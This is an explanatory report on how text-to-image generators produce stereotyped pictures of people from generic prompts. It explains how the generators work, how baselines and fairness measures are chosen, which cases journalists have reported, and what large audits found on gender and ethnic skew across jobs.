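# Stereotyped images from text-to-image generators under generic prompts, and their harm to dignity and equality

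## Generic prompts, stereotypes and the harms at issue

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written request, called a prompt. DALL-E, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, was among the first to attract wide public attention. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen followed, and image generation is now common in chat assistants and design software. *Rendering misrepresentation* (Baum and Villasenor, 2024) puts the number of AI-generated images at over 34 million a day as of December 2023. In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image model to ChatGPT, and 130 million users made more than 700 million images with it in the first week, according to the news item *New Image Generator for OpenAI API*.

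Many prompts are generic, meaning that they name a person, a job, a role or a trait ("a doctor", "a successful person") without specifying sex, ethnicity, age or other group membership. The resulting pictures often show a narrow range of people, such as men for leaders and women for cleaners. When a prompt names an ethnic or national group, the pictures often show clichés about that group. Critics argue that such output harms the dignity and equality of the people it portrays or leaves out, and some argue that it violates their rights.

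### How a prompt becomes an image

Developers train a generator on captioned pictures, often billions of them from the web. *Imagen 3* (2024) describes how Google paired each training picture with an original caption (from web pages' alt text or human descriptions) and with synthetic captions written by its Gemini language models. Google removed violent, unsafe, low-quality and AI-generated pictures, and gave near-duplicates less weight. During training, the word "doctor" becomes associated with whatever the pictures captioned "doctor" tend to show, including things the captions never mention.

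A separate neural network, called a text encoder, turns the prompt into numbers that the image model can use. Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP-type encoder (CLIP is a model that matches pictures with captions), while some newer systems use a large language model.

Most generators then work by diffusion, which Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, set out in its standard form. A first network compresses a training picture into a smaller grid of numbers, $z_0$. The training procedure spoils this grid by mixing in random noise $\epsilon$:

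$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The step number $t$ sets how much of the picture remains and how much is noise. The image model receives the noisy grid, the step number and the encoded caption $c$, and predicts the noise. Generation reverses the process, starting from pure noise and repeatedly removing a little of what the model predicts to be noise. Yamamoto and colleagues used 28 steps with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A final network expands the cleaned grid into a picture. The same prompt with a different random start gives a different picture, so researchers have to run a prompt many times to learn a generator's typical output.

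Guidance is what holds the result to the prompt. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and another with an empty prompt, and the system exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)]$$

With $w = 1$, this is the prediction with the prompt. Yamamoto and colleagues set $w$ to 4.5, which multiplied the change that "doctor" made to the prediction by 4.5.

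OpenAI's GPT Image 1 is an autoregressive model, not a diffusion model. It predicts each part of a picture from the parts it has already generated, much as a language model continues a text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes this image generator as part of the GPT-4o model. The difference from diffusion matters little for generic prompts, since both designs complete a picture from learned patterns.

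### What "a doctor" leaves open

A sentence can mention a doctor without specifying the doctor's sex, but a photograph of a doctor facing the camera shows a person of some apparent sex, age and skin colour, in particular clothes and a particular room. Google treats choosing these details as part of the generator's task, which is to follow the prompt "whilst filling in all of the underspecified aspects of the scene".

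Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, call these completions "implicit decisions" and attribute them to patterns from the training data together with the initial noise. Most are harmless, such as choosing red for "A photo of flowers" when the prompt doesn't specify a colour. But the same mechanism produces men for professional roles, and it consistently produces Donald Trump for "USA President".

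There is some evidence about when an image generator settles the details that a prompt leaves open. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to read Stable Diffusion's internal state partway through a run and answer questions about the finished picture. The language model could already read layout, lighting and viewpoint fairly well at step 6 of 28, and it could read clothing, hair and colours much better later in the run. Its wrong answers at early steps might only mean that it missed information that was already there. The prompt's direct contribution also shrank towards the end of the run, and the researchers suggest that the later steps rely more on the partly formed picture.

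Even neutrally worded prompts produce demographically skewed images. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) ran four prompts, including "a person, photorealistic" and "someone, photorealistic", 400 times each on two commercial products, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. More than 96% of the people in both sets looked white. Gemini produced mostly women, and GPT mostly men. Because identical prompts gave opposite results on sex, that skew must come from the systems and not from the English wording alone.

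Users can name the sex or ethnicity they want, but this does not always work. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, asked the model Qwen-Image for "a woman mover helping with relocation" and got a man in every image they sampled.

### The layers of a product

In many products, a language model changes or expands the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, a step known as prompt rewriting. Baum and Villasenor could observe this in DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024 because the product let them read the rewritten text. "Generate a banana" became a paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background. "A group of rich people" became, in the example they give, "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people" outside a mansion, and slightly fewer than half of 20 such images showed some range of skin tones. When they dropped "a group of" from the prompt, the rewritten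 text no longer mentioned diversity, and the images lost most of their variety.

Their most useful test used the prompt "a successful person". The rewritten prompts added details such as a tailored suit, a modern office and a city skyline. None of the 20 mentioned ethnicity, sex or age, yet all 20 pictures showed someone who appeared white, male and young. The image model therefore introduced these traits. Twenty pictures from one product are a small sample, but few outside tests separate the effects of prompt rewriting from those of the image model this clearly.

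Users often have no control over the rewriting. Microsoft's developer page *Prompt transformation* states that customers of its Azure service cannot turn off rewriting for DALL-E 3, and that the rewriting varies from run to run. OpenAI's developer reference, *Images*, includes a field for the revised prompt, so it can at least be possible to read the new text. Newer products do more before producing an image. The "thinking mode" described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) can first search the web and reason about a basic prompt.

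Filters are another layer. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model checks each request against the company's policies before generation. A monitor then checks all text and images going into the generator, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. The card reports how often unsafe pictures got through, by categories such as sexual content, hate, violence and extremism. No category covers who appears in a picture when the prompt doesn't specify. A picture of a male doctor violates no policy, so this kind of filter has no basis for blocking it, even if the generator has already produced 99 others.

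Filters can still distort a count of the people in generated images, because the count includes only the images that the generator returns. When Dai and colleagues sent their neutral prompts to Google's Nano Banana 2, it returned no image for 21.2% of requests, mostly ones touching on race, religion or profession. GPT Image 2 returned images for nearly all requests.

All this limits what an audit can establish. An audit here is a study that sends set prompts to a generator many times and records who appears and how. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), an audit of 27 systems, made the usual compromise. It ran downloadable models with default settings and fixed random starts, but had to test proprietary ones as deployed. A closed product's images result from its training data, image model, prompt rewriting and filters together, so an audit can show what users get but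 not which layer is responsible.

It can be unclear which product an audit covers. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes two ways for developers to use the same image model, either directly or through a chat model that uses it as a tool, and an audit of one may not hold for the other. Google warns that products built on Imagen 3 may perform differently from the version it tested. Versions also change quickly, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

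### Stereotypes, representational harm and unbalanced content

A stereotype is a belief that ties a social group to a fixed role, trait or setting. Dai and colleagues collected stereotypes in a testable form, each linking a theme to one group as opposed to another, such as "fast and athletic" to a Black person as opposed to a White person. Twelve raters reviewed 100 of these links and accepted them as real stereotypes in 75.9% of their judgments. As the athletic example shows, a stereotype need not be an insult. Stereotyped output is an image, or a pattern across many images, that makes such a link.

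Representational harm is harm done by how a group is shown or left out. It is usually contrasted with allocative harm, where a system affects who gets a job, a benefit or some other resource. *Back to the Communities* (2025), which applies a taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues to image generators, also distinguishes quality-of-service harm, where a system works worse for some users. These harms can occur together. For example, a generator that cannot draw a user's traditional clothing correctly serves that user badly and misrepresents the user's group.

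*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) lists stereotyping, demeaning and erasing a group among the forms of representational harm. On erasure, *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes leaving a group out from showing it with the symbols of another, usually dominant, group, so that what is distinctive about it disappears. Counting faces can detect the first but would miss the second, since members of the group may be present but shown in another group's dress, houses or ceremonies.

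These lists rely heavily on the word "harm", but in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) say that definitions of representational harms are commonly under-specified. For systems that generate language, they propose separating what a system does from the real-world effects of that behaviour. The same distinction is useful for images. Finding that a generator drew 95 men describes its behaviour, and a claim that this harmed women needs separate evidence.

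A further difficulty with many generic prompts is that no single image is at fault. *Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024), a legal analysis, distinguishes demeaning and abusive content, which can consist of one image, from inadequate representation, which appears only in a larger set of outputs. A plainer name for the latter is unbalanced content, meaning that one group dominates across many images, none of which is objectionable by itself. Several hundred images of surgeons with hardly a woman among them are unbalanced content. They are also stereotyped output, because the pattern ties the job to men.

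Totals across prompts can hide stereotyping. If a generator draws only men for "a doctor" and only women for "a nurse", the totals for men and women will be equal when both prompts are used equally often. Google recognised this problem and also measured the share of prompts whose images all fell into a single category. For perceived gender, the share was 50% for Imagen 2 and 15.48% for Imagen 3.

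The people in these images do not exist, so their sex and ethnicity can only be perceived from their appearance. Human raters or classifier software assign the labels. Some group memberships are hardly visible. For prompts about disability, sexual orientation, nationality and socioeconomic status, the software judges that Dai and colleagues used could identify neither of the contrasted attributes in more than 70% of neutral images. A low count of stereotypes about such groups is therefore weak evidence that the generator avoids stereotyping them.

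This report uses working definitions of dignity and equality. Dignity is every person's standing as someone of equal worth, whom others should treat as an individual and not merely as a member of a group. Equality means substantive equality, which concerns people's actual standing and enjoyment of their rights, not only whether the law treats them identically.

### Four baselines and a worked example

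To call output skewed is to compare it with something, and that something is the baseline. Hacker and colleagues distinguish empirical baselines, such as the present share of women in a job, from normative ones, such as equal representation. At least four are available:

- **Equal shares.** Each group appears equally often. This is simple for two sexes and awkward for ethnicity, where the answer depends on how many groups one lists.
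- **Shares in the population or occupation.** The pictures match the people who live in a place or do a job. Baum and Villasenor point out that realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should differ. For "a doctor", with no country named, it is unclear whose statistics apply.
- **A target not yet reached.** The pictures show a job as it ought to become. Google's aim of reflecting that "anyone can be a doctor or a nurse" is close to this, though it sets no number.
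- **Random selection.** A lottery fills in each detail the prompt leaves open. This judges the procedure more than the result, and somebody still has to decide what goes into the lottery. A draw from all adults and a draw from all working surgeons would give very different pictures.

*Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) offers a general measure of such imbalances and identifies choosing a suitable reference distribution as a remaining challenge. That choice is partly a moral question, and it clearly affects how large the measured imbalance is.

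Suppose 40% of workers in some job are women, and a researcher who requests 100 pictures of someone doing it gets 95 men and 5 women. The Fairness Discrepancy, a common measure that Zaleska and colleagues use, is the straight-line distance between the baseline shares and the output shares. If the baseline is equal shares, the discrepancy is $\sqrt{(0.50-0.95)^2 + (0.50-0.05)^2} \approx 0.64$.

| Baseline | Women expected | Women shown | Shortfall | Fairness Discrepancy |
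|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 5 | 45 | 0.64 |
| Share in the occupation | 40 | 5 | 35 | 0.49 |

The output is skewed on either baseline. Women appear in 5% of the pictures, which is a tenth of an equal share and an eighth of their 40% share of the workforce in that job. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because if each picture had a 40% chance of showing a woman, a set of 100 would nearly always contain between 30 and 50 pictures of women. The comparison with the workforce also shows amplification, since men are 60% of the workers but 95% of the people pictured. Amplification means that the imbalance is larger in the output than in the baseline or, in other studies, than in the training data.

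If women held only 5% of these jobs, the same 100 pictures would match the occupation's share of women exactly, and a defender could call them accurate. They would still be 45 women short of equal shares. The choice of baseline matters most in jobs that one sex already dominates, where a stereotype is also likely to have some statistical basis.

### The charge

The case against stereotyped output has three steps:

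1. The output is skewed, relative to a baseline that someone can defend.
2. The skew affects people. Viewers may come to believe or choose differently, or the people portrayed may feel insulted or invisible.
3. That effect infringes dignity or equality.

Audits can settle much of the first step but very little of the second. A user who asks for one picture of a surgeon gets one man, and hardly anyone outside a research project sees a hundred such pictures side by side. Researchers would need experiments on viewers to find out whether a pattern spread over millions of separate requests changes anyone's mind, and they would need to ask the people portrayed how it feels to be its subject. The third step is moral and legal. An effect on beliefs could be real but too small, or too much like that of existing advertising and film, to count as a wrong. A critic might also skip the second step by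 arguing that a demeaning portrayal wrongs people whether or not it influences anyone.

The legal claim has to be that the images violate rights indirectly, by influencing people's attitudes and, through those attitudes, how they later treat others. The generator does not refuse anyone a job or a loan, so no particular person can complain of a decision against them.

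## Cases reported by journalists, campaign groups and professionals

Much of the early evidence of stereotyped output came from people who typed a few prompts into a generator and published the results. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, did this in *Some image generators produce more problematic stereotypes than others*, apparently from late 2023. It gave the same four prompts to Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and the Russian model Kandinsky. It included Firefly because Adobe had said that countering harmful bias was a priority.

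For the prompt "A presidential candidate is giving a speech in the street", Midjourney drew only white men who looked American. For a Chinese businessperson eating Spanish food in Barcelona, it always drew a man, very often overweight. Kandinsky's Chinese businesspeople ate with their hands, and Firefly's used chopsticks. Midjourney's doctors were white men who seemed to live in the 1950s. Firefly varied sex and skin tone, apparently by rewriting the prompt. It also matched the flags to the user's country, so it wrongly drew presidential candidates for Spain and Germany, where citizens don't elect a president. When asked for a doctor from Ghana talking with a child in an Oslo hospital, none of the three generators drew a dark-skinned doctor with a light-skinned child.

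It is unclear from the article whether each generator produced 16 pictures per prompt or 16 in total. If it was 16 in total, each finding may be based on only four pictures.

### What four or sixteen pictures can show

Suppose that a generator has the same probability $p$ of drawing a woman each time, and that each picture is independent of the others. The chance of getting no women in $n$ pictures is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

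$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If the true share of women were any higher, more than 95% of samples of that size would include at least one woman.

| Pictures, none showing a woman | Women's true share could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 100 | 3% |

Four pictures of men don't rule out a generator that draws women half the time, although sixteen would. But a generator that draws women 10% of the time would still return 16 men in a row almost one time in five. For a role like presidential candidate, which few women have held, even 16 pictures of men may not show whether the generator is stereotyping or accurately reflecting the past.

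The formula also assumes that the pictures are independent, which isn't always true of generated pictures. Elhosary (2025), in *Pixels of Prejudice*, asked DALL-E 3 for four pictures for each of 300 prompts on news topics such as poverty, migration and terrorism. The four pictures for each prompt were nearly identical, with the same kind of person in the same composition, so they gave little more information than one picture would.

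Where Elhosary's prompts left sex open, 624 of 836 pictures (74.6%) showed men. Elhosary's significance test gave a chi-square value of 203, but it treated every picture as a separate observation even though the pictures came in sets of four. Counting each set as one observation would reduce the value to about 51, which is still far more than chance would produce if the generator drew both sexes equally. A bigger problem is that Elhosary wrote 230 of the 300 prompts as follow-ups to stereotypes in earlier pictures, so the overall percentage depends partly on which follow-ups Elhosary chose to try.

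Elhosary's follow-up prompts are more useful as individual cases. "Poor person" produced four distressed Black men, and "poor woman" produced distressed Black women. A prompt for a poor family in a food line first produced dark-skinned people in tattered clothes. When Elhosary added the word "hopeful", the generator produced a well-groomed, lighter-skinned family with blue eyes.

### Pictures of leaders

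An image generator that returned only men for the prompt "great leader" would illustrate the problem. This example is hypothetical, since nobody appears to have published a test of that exact prompt, but several documented cases are similar.

The best known case involves Leena Nair, the chief executive of Chanel. On a visit to Microsoft's headquarters, Nair and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a picture of a senior leadership team from Chanel visiting Microsoft. The picture showed only men in suits, although 76% of Chanel's employees are women. Rogelberg (2025), in *Chanel’s CEO went to Microsoft HQ and asked ChatGPT to show her*, an article that *Fortune* first ran in October 2024, reports that *Fortune* tried the same prompt and got five women and three men, all apparently white. OpenAI might have changed ChatGPT in between, or the two pictures might just differ by chance. One picture from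 each attempt isn't enough to tell, and the people within a picture can't be counted as independent samples because they were generated together.

*Gender bias in AI*, by the commercial comparison site Finder, has a much larger sample. Finder gave ten prompts, including "a successful investor" and "the CEO of a successful company", to ten image generators available within ChatGPT, and 99 of the 100 pictures showed white men. Even if the one exception was a woman, women's true share across these prompts was very probably below 5%. This is good evidence of a strong skew in the version Finder used, though the total doesn't show how the skew varied between prompts. By contrast, 9 of the 10 pictures for "a secretary" showed women.

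Smaller tests suggest that products differ. When eWeek's *AI Bias Test* asked three assistants for an image of a CEO, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot drew white men and Gemini drew a white woman. *Gender Disparities in AI-generated Images of Hospital Leadership in the United States*, a much larger study, found that Google's Imagen 3 depicted close to equal numbers of men and women as hospital leaders, although men were overrepresented across the three generators combined.

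In an early test, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) asked DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion for pictures of an engineer, a scientist, a mathematician and an IT expert. *Reproducing inequality* (UNDP, 2023) reports that 75–100% of the pictures showed men, and compares this with women's 28–40% share of graduates in science and technology. It does not give the number of pictures, which makes the result hard to interpret. The range would fit sets of four pictures. If the sets were that small, a generator that matched the graduates' gender split exactly would still return four men 13–27% of the time, and three men out of four would be a common result.

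In a larger test, described in WIA Report's *Artificial Intelligence's Views of Women in Science Are More Biased* (2023), Stable Diffusion drew 6 apparent women in 100 pictures of a "photorealistic scientist" and 1 in 100 pictures of a "photorealistic engineer". Given the sample size, the model's true rates of drawing apparent women for these prompts were very probably below 12% and 5%, respectively.

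### The Washington Post's prompts

In November 2023 Nitasha Tiku, Kevin Schaul and Szu Yu Chen of *The Washington Post* published pictures from Stable Diffusion XL. They concluded that image tools "have a tendency to spin up disturbing clichés", a line that Baum and Villasenor quote. The photography site PetaPixel then ran the newspaper's prompts through Midjourney and an older version of DALL-E, and set the results side by side in *Which AI Image Generator is The Most Biased?* (2023).

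Stable Diffusion showed only non-white people for the prompt "a portrait photo of a person at social services". Midjourney showed only white people, though PetaPixel doubted that it had interpreted the prompt correctly, and DALL-E's results fell in between. For "a productive person", PetaPixel judged that Stable Diffusion did badly on diversity and that DALL-E showed no apparent stereotype. PetaPixel called Stable Diffusion's pictures of a person cleaning "downright offensive" and found some variety in those from the other two generators. For "Toys in Iraq", Stable Diffusion and Midjourney produced toy soldiers with guns in a war zone, while DALL-E produced ordinary toys.

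PetaPixel gives no counts or criteria for these verdicts, so they are one outlet's impressions of a small set of pictures. The stark contrasts are still informative. For "Muslim people", Stable Diffusion returned only men with head coverings, while Midjourney returned almost entirely women with head coverings. The sexes differed, but both generators reduced Muslim identity to head coverings.

### Selection and changing products

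People publish surprising pictures and discard dull ones. If a generator drew men and women equally often and returned four pictures per prompt, about one prompt in 16 would produce four men. Someone who tried ten prompts would have a 48% chance of getting at least one all-male set. If an article showed only that set, readers could not tell it from the output of a badly skewed generator. The published bounds on small samples are valid only if the author reports every prompt and every picture.

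Reporters can limit selective reporting by fixing the list of prompts beforehand. For *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, AlgorithmWatch wrote four gender-neutral prompts about politicians, in English and German. It ran each one for every candidate of Germany's main democratic parties in the 2024 European election, using Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E. Including every candidate left AlgorithmWatch little room to pick only the worst cases. It found attempts to correct the worst biases in most of the tools, but these corrections were hidden from users.

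The tester's account can also affect the result, since a chat assistant may use earlier conversations. For Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it*, the tester opened a new ChatGPT account in April 2026, turned off memory and web search, and started a new chat for each of 11 job prompts. The tester also recorded the date, model version and exact wording. Few of the earlier cases include this much information, so most can't be repeated properly.

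BMJ Group's *Images do not align with medical workforce statistics* describes a test in which the doctors pictured varied considerably with minor changes to the prompt, such as adding "NHS" (the UK's National Health Service). A finding about "a doctor" may therefore not hold for "an NHS doctor", even with the same product.

Most of the cases from 2023 concern versions that providers have since replaced, so they can't show what current products do. But newer versions don't necessarily fix the problem. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of four Stable Diffusion generations, found a larger gender skew in Stable Diffusion XL than in the older version 1.5.

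### A Black doctor and a white child

The most widely discussed case shows that a generator can produce stereotyped images, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens. Arsenii Alenichev, Koen Peeters Grietens and Patricia Kingori described it in *The Lancet Global Health* in August 2023. According to the Ethox Centre at Oxford, they used Midjourney 5.1, released that May, to try to reverse two stereotypes common in global health images: the white saviour and the suffering Black child. They prompted it for images of Black African doctors or traditional healers giving medicine, vaccines or care to sick white children.

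The counts come from an NPR report, Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023). The children were Black in more than 350 pictures of doctors, and Alenichev estimated that the doctors were white in 22 of them. The researchers also made 152 pictures of traditional healers, of which 25 showed white men in beads and bold prints and only one showed a Black healer with a white child. Alenichev stressed that the work was not a rigorous study.

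These prompts name the ethnicity of both people, so they are not generic, which makes the case unusual. It is also stronger in one respect, because the output did not match what the researchers asked for, and no baseline is needed to see that it was wrong.

Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and white suffering children when asked for them separately, but failed when asked to combine them. Part of the explanation could be technical, as image generators often mix up the attributes of two people in one picture. But random mixing should have produced the requested pairing about as often as its reverse. Midjourney drew a white doctor with Black children 22 times and never drew a Black doctor with a white child, which suggests that learned associations also played a part. However, the white saviour pictures made up only about 6% of the doctor pictures. Most of the doctor pictures showed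 a Black doctor treating Black children, which fails to follow the prompt but is much less offensive.

The team also tried a generic prompt, "HIV patient receiving care". Of 150 pictures, 148 showed Black patients. Most people with HIV live in sub-Saharan Africa, so pictures that reflected the worldwide population with HIV would show mostly Black patients, but not almost 99%.

Axbom's *Generative AI can not generate its way out of prejudice* describes a repeat of the experiment in Stable Diffusion with similarly troubling results, and AlgorithmWatch's Oslo prompt failed in three generators. In Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*, the Stanford researcher Pratyusha Kalluri recalls asking DALL-E for a disabled person leading a meeting. DALL-E drew a visibly disabled person watching someone else lead.

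Users with enough skill and patience can sometimes get past such failures. The Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua told NPR that when he gave Midjourney the prompt "elegant African man on the runway", it produced images of poor people in tattered clothes. He then supplied about 40 reference pictures, some edited by hand, and eventually got images of the well-dressed older Africans he wanted.

Individual cases can also prompt providers to act. Baum and Villasenor say that criticism such as the *Post*'s led developers to make changes. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people after users posted examples of its overcorrection.

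### Pictures that organisations published

Few people see the images a generator produces in a test unless someone publishes them. In an early example of publication, BuzzFeed ran a series in July 2023 showing Midjourney's versions of a Barbie doll for every country. AlgorithmWatch described the pictures as gross stereotypes of gender and nationality.

Aid organisations are the best documented users of such images. In 2023 a World Health Organization body posted a picture of a Black child in dirty clothes, alone in a ploughed field, with the words "When you smoke, I starve". The WHO confirmed to NPR that the picture came from Midjourney. It said it had wanted to avoid exposing real children to tobacco or stigmatising them with language about starvation, and that companion pictures showed children of various ethnicities. *The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024)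 lists Amnesty International, Plan International and Charity Right as other organisations that had used AI-generated pictures.

By late 2025 Alenichev had collected more than 100 synthetic pictures from charity campaigns, according to Futurism's *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money*. Some came from a Plan International campaign against child marriage. Alenichev calls the genre "poverty porn 2.0".

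Stock libraries, which sell ready-made pictures to publishers and charities, carry the same material. When PetaPixel searched Freepik for "poverty", it found only AI-generated pictures (*Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos*, 2025). Freepik's chief executive, Joaquín Abela, told *The Guardian* that customer demand was driving the trend and that the platform was not responsible for it. The pictures for sale carry clear AI labels, as Benest acknowledges in *Why AI-generated 'poverty porn' fake images need to be stopped* (2025), but the labels don't make them less stereotyped.

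There is less evidence from news. Elhosary names *Le Monde* and *Le Parisien* among the newspapers that have adopted image generators, but made the study's stereotyped pictures for research.

Published pictures are also weak evidence of a generator's defaults, because the prompts are usually unknown. A charity that publishes a generated picture of a starving African child may have asked for exactly that, in which case the stereotype came from the person who wrote the prompt.

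Aid agencies used such pictures long before they had image generators. A study in *The Lancet Global Health* in January 2023 criticised roughly 1,000 photographs from the World Bank and other organisations for showing African people out of context or featuring vulnerable-looking Black children. Sadki (2026) describes an aid-sector discussion in which some panellists rejected the idea that real photography is inherently ethical. Generators make such pictures cheaper to produce. A photographer's work on a global health shoot can cost thousands of dollars and take several days to organise, as Alenichev and colleagues point out, while a generated picture takes minutes and requires nobody's consent.

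## Audits that count who appears for a job, a role or a trait

Audits use far larger samples than most of the reported cases. Auditors must choose the prompts, the number of pictures, who or what labels the people in them, the baseline, and how to test the difference from it. Audits of the same generator sometimes produce sharply different results, and these choices are the first possible explanation to check.

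### From a prompt list to a percentage

Most audits put job titles into a fixed sentence, which has to be worded carefully. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, found that "a surgeon" often produced a group of people, so they asked for "a portrait of a surgeon" instead. They also asked for realistic photography, because 5 of 100 trial pictures were in other styles. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, went beyond jobs and wrote 3,217 prompts about everyday activities, objects and settings.

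The number of pictures sets the margin of error. If a share $p$ of $n$ pictures show women, the 95% margin is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a generator that draws women half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way with 20 pictures, 10 with 100 and 3 with 1,000. Many audits use 100 pictures per job, which is enough to show that a nearly all-male job is skewed, but too few to detect a small skew in a job near 50%. *GLEaN* (2026) used more than 1,000 pictures for each of 40 prompts, including "a leader" and "a janitor".

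Auditors next label the people in the pictures. Vandewiele and colleagues sorted 15,000 pictures into men and women by eye. Most auditors use face classifiers such as FairFace or DeepFace, which guess sex and ethnicity, and some now use a general-purpose model that can describe pictures. Auditors also discard pictures that don't fit their categories. Girrbach and colleagues requested about 3.2 million pictures and kept 2.3 million, after removing those with no people and those that showed men and women together. Scenes that a generator usually fills with men and women together therefore contribute little to their results.

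The last step is to compare the counts with a baseline. In the October 2026 dataset paper *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali asked Midjourney for one picture of each of 67 jobs. They got 55 men, 11 women and one person whose sex was unclear. If men and women were equally likely to appear, a split this uneven would occur about four times in 100 million, so Midjourney clearly leaned male across this list. The test can't show whether Midjourney leans male for any single job, since each has only one picture. The result also depends on the list, which included firefighters, astronauts and bikers, so a generator that matched the real workforce in every job might fail the same test.

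Because totals can hide opposite skews between jobs, Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, scored each prompt separately and then averaged. Their measure is the mean absolute deviation (MAD):

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left|P(x) - 0.5\right|$$

Here $X$ is the set of prompts and $P(x)$ is the share of one sex in the pictures for prompt $x$. A score of 0 means that every prompt gave equal numbers of men and women, and 0.5 means that every prompt gave only one sex. Even a generator equally likely to show a man or a woman would score above zero by chance. Its score would be about 0.04 with 100 pictures per prompt and about 0.19 with four, because four pictures often split three to one or four to nil.

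### The first audits

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) prompted Stable Diffusion with ten jobs and ten traits or descriptions, and generated 100 pictures for each. A classifier labelled 99% of the pictured software developers as white, compared with 56% of actual software developers in the United States. It labelled every pictured flight attendant as a woman. Bianchi and colleagues used American statistics because the main training dataset came from the United States.

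The researchers described the pictures for traits without counting them. "An attractive person" produced faces close to a white ideal, with pale skin or blue eyes, while "a poor person" and "a thug" produced dark-skinned faces. "A person cleaning" produced only feminine-looking faces. The researchers featured striking cases to alert people to a risk. Their twenty prompts show that a widely used generator could produce extreme skews, but not how often an ordinary prompt did so.

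In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) compared images of 43 jobs from DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion with US labour statistics, using both software and paid human raters. The share of women was within 5% of the official figure for only eight jobs in DALL-E 2 and seven in Stable Diffusion. DALL-E 2 produced no images of Black workers for 72% of the jobs, and Stable Diffusion produced none for 37%.

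Neither system's pictures matched the actual workforce, and the errors went in both directions. Stable Diffusion showed too few women as bartenders and too many as pilots and police officers. For the prompt "person", 70% of DALL-E 2's pictures showed men, while 66% of Stable Diffusion's showed women. These results complicate any simple claim that generators leave women out.

Naik and Nushi also compared the generators with image search, which later audits mostly don't do. Earlier research had found that image search slightly underrepresented women: if women held 50% of the jobs in an occupation, they would appear in about 45% of the search results. The generators' skew was much larger. DALL-E 2 drew almost no women as chief executives or computer programmers, while Google's image search did show some. Both use pictures from the web, so the web's imbalance alone doesn't explain the size of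 the generators' skew.

The other large audit of this period was *Stable Bias* (2023), by Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and colleagues, which covered about 150 jobs. *Newer Is Not Fairer* summarises its result as pervasive male and white dominance. Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, say instead that the output reflected US labour demographics but consistently underrepresented marginalised groups. Both descriptions could be right, because a generator's images can match the real order of jobs from most male to most female and still show too few women or Black people in nearly all of them.

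### Open models compared

Anyone can download and run open-weight models. Auditors like them because no hidden step rewrites the prompt and other researchers can repeat the test. Vandewiele and colleagues compared six of these models on five hospital jobs. For each job, they asked for a plain "portrait" and for one described as "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral". The table gives the percentage of men, averaged over these five versions of the prompt.

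| Job | HunyuanImage 2.1 | HiDream-I1 | Qwen-Image | FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 23 | 92 | 97 |
| Cardiologist | 93 | 96 | 100 | 73 | 92 | 93 |
| Hospital director | 85 | 43 | 100 | 17 | 85 | 82 |
| Paramedic | 100 | 93 | 93 | 9 | 67 | 63 |
| Nurse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the most striking result, the six models produced 3,000 pictures of nurses without a single man, although about 13% of registered nurses in the United States are men. A generator that matched the American workforce would have produced about 380 pictures of men. The models thus amplified the imbalance in a job that women already dominate. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain this, because people labelled the pictures and found almost no ambiguous cases.

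FLUX.1 was an exception to the pattern for the other jobs, as most of its surgeons, directors and paramedics were women. Its results also depended heavily on the adjective in the prompt. Men made up 67% of its surgeons in "corporate" portraits and 5% in "beautiful" ones. The share of men among HiDream's hospital directors fell from 72% with no adjective to 15% with "beautiful". The adjectives had little effect on Qwen-Image's results, except for paramedics.

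The experiment shows, among other things, that the adjectives carry stereotypes of their own. The averages in the table therefore aren't quite the models' defaults, since one prompt in five specified a beautiful person.

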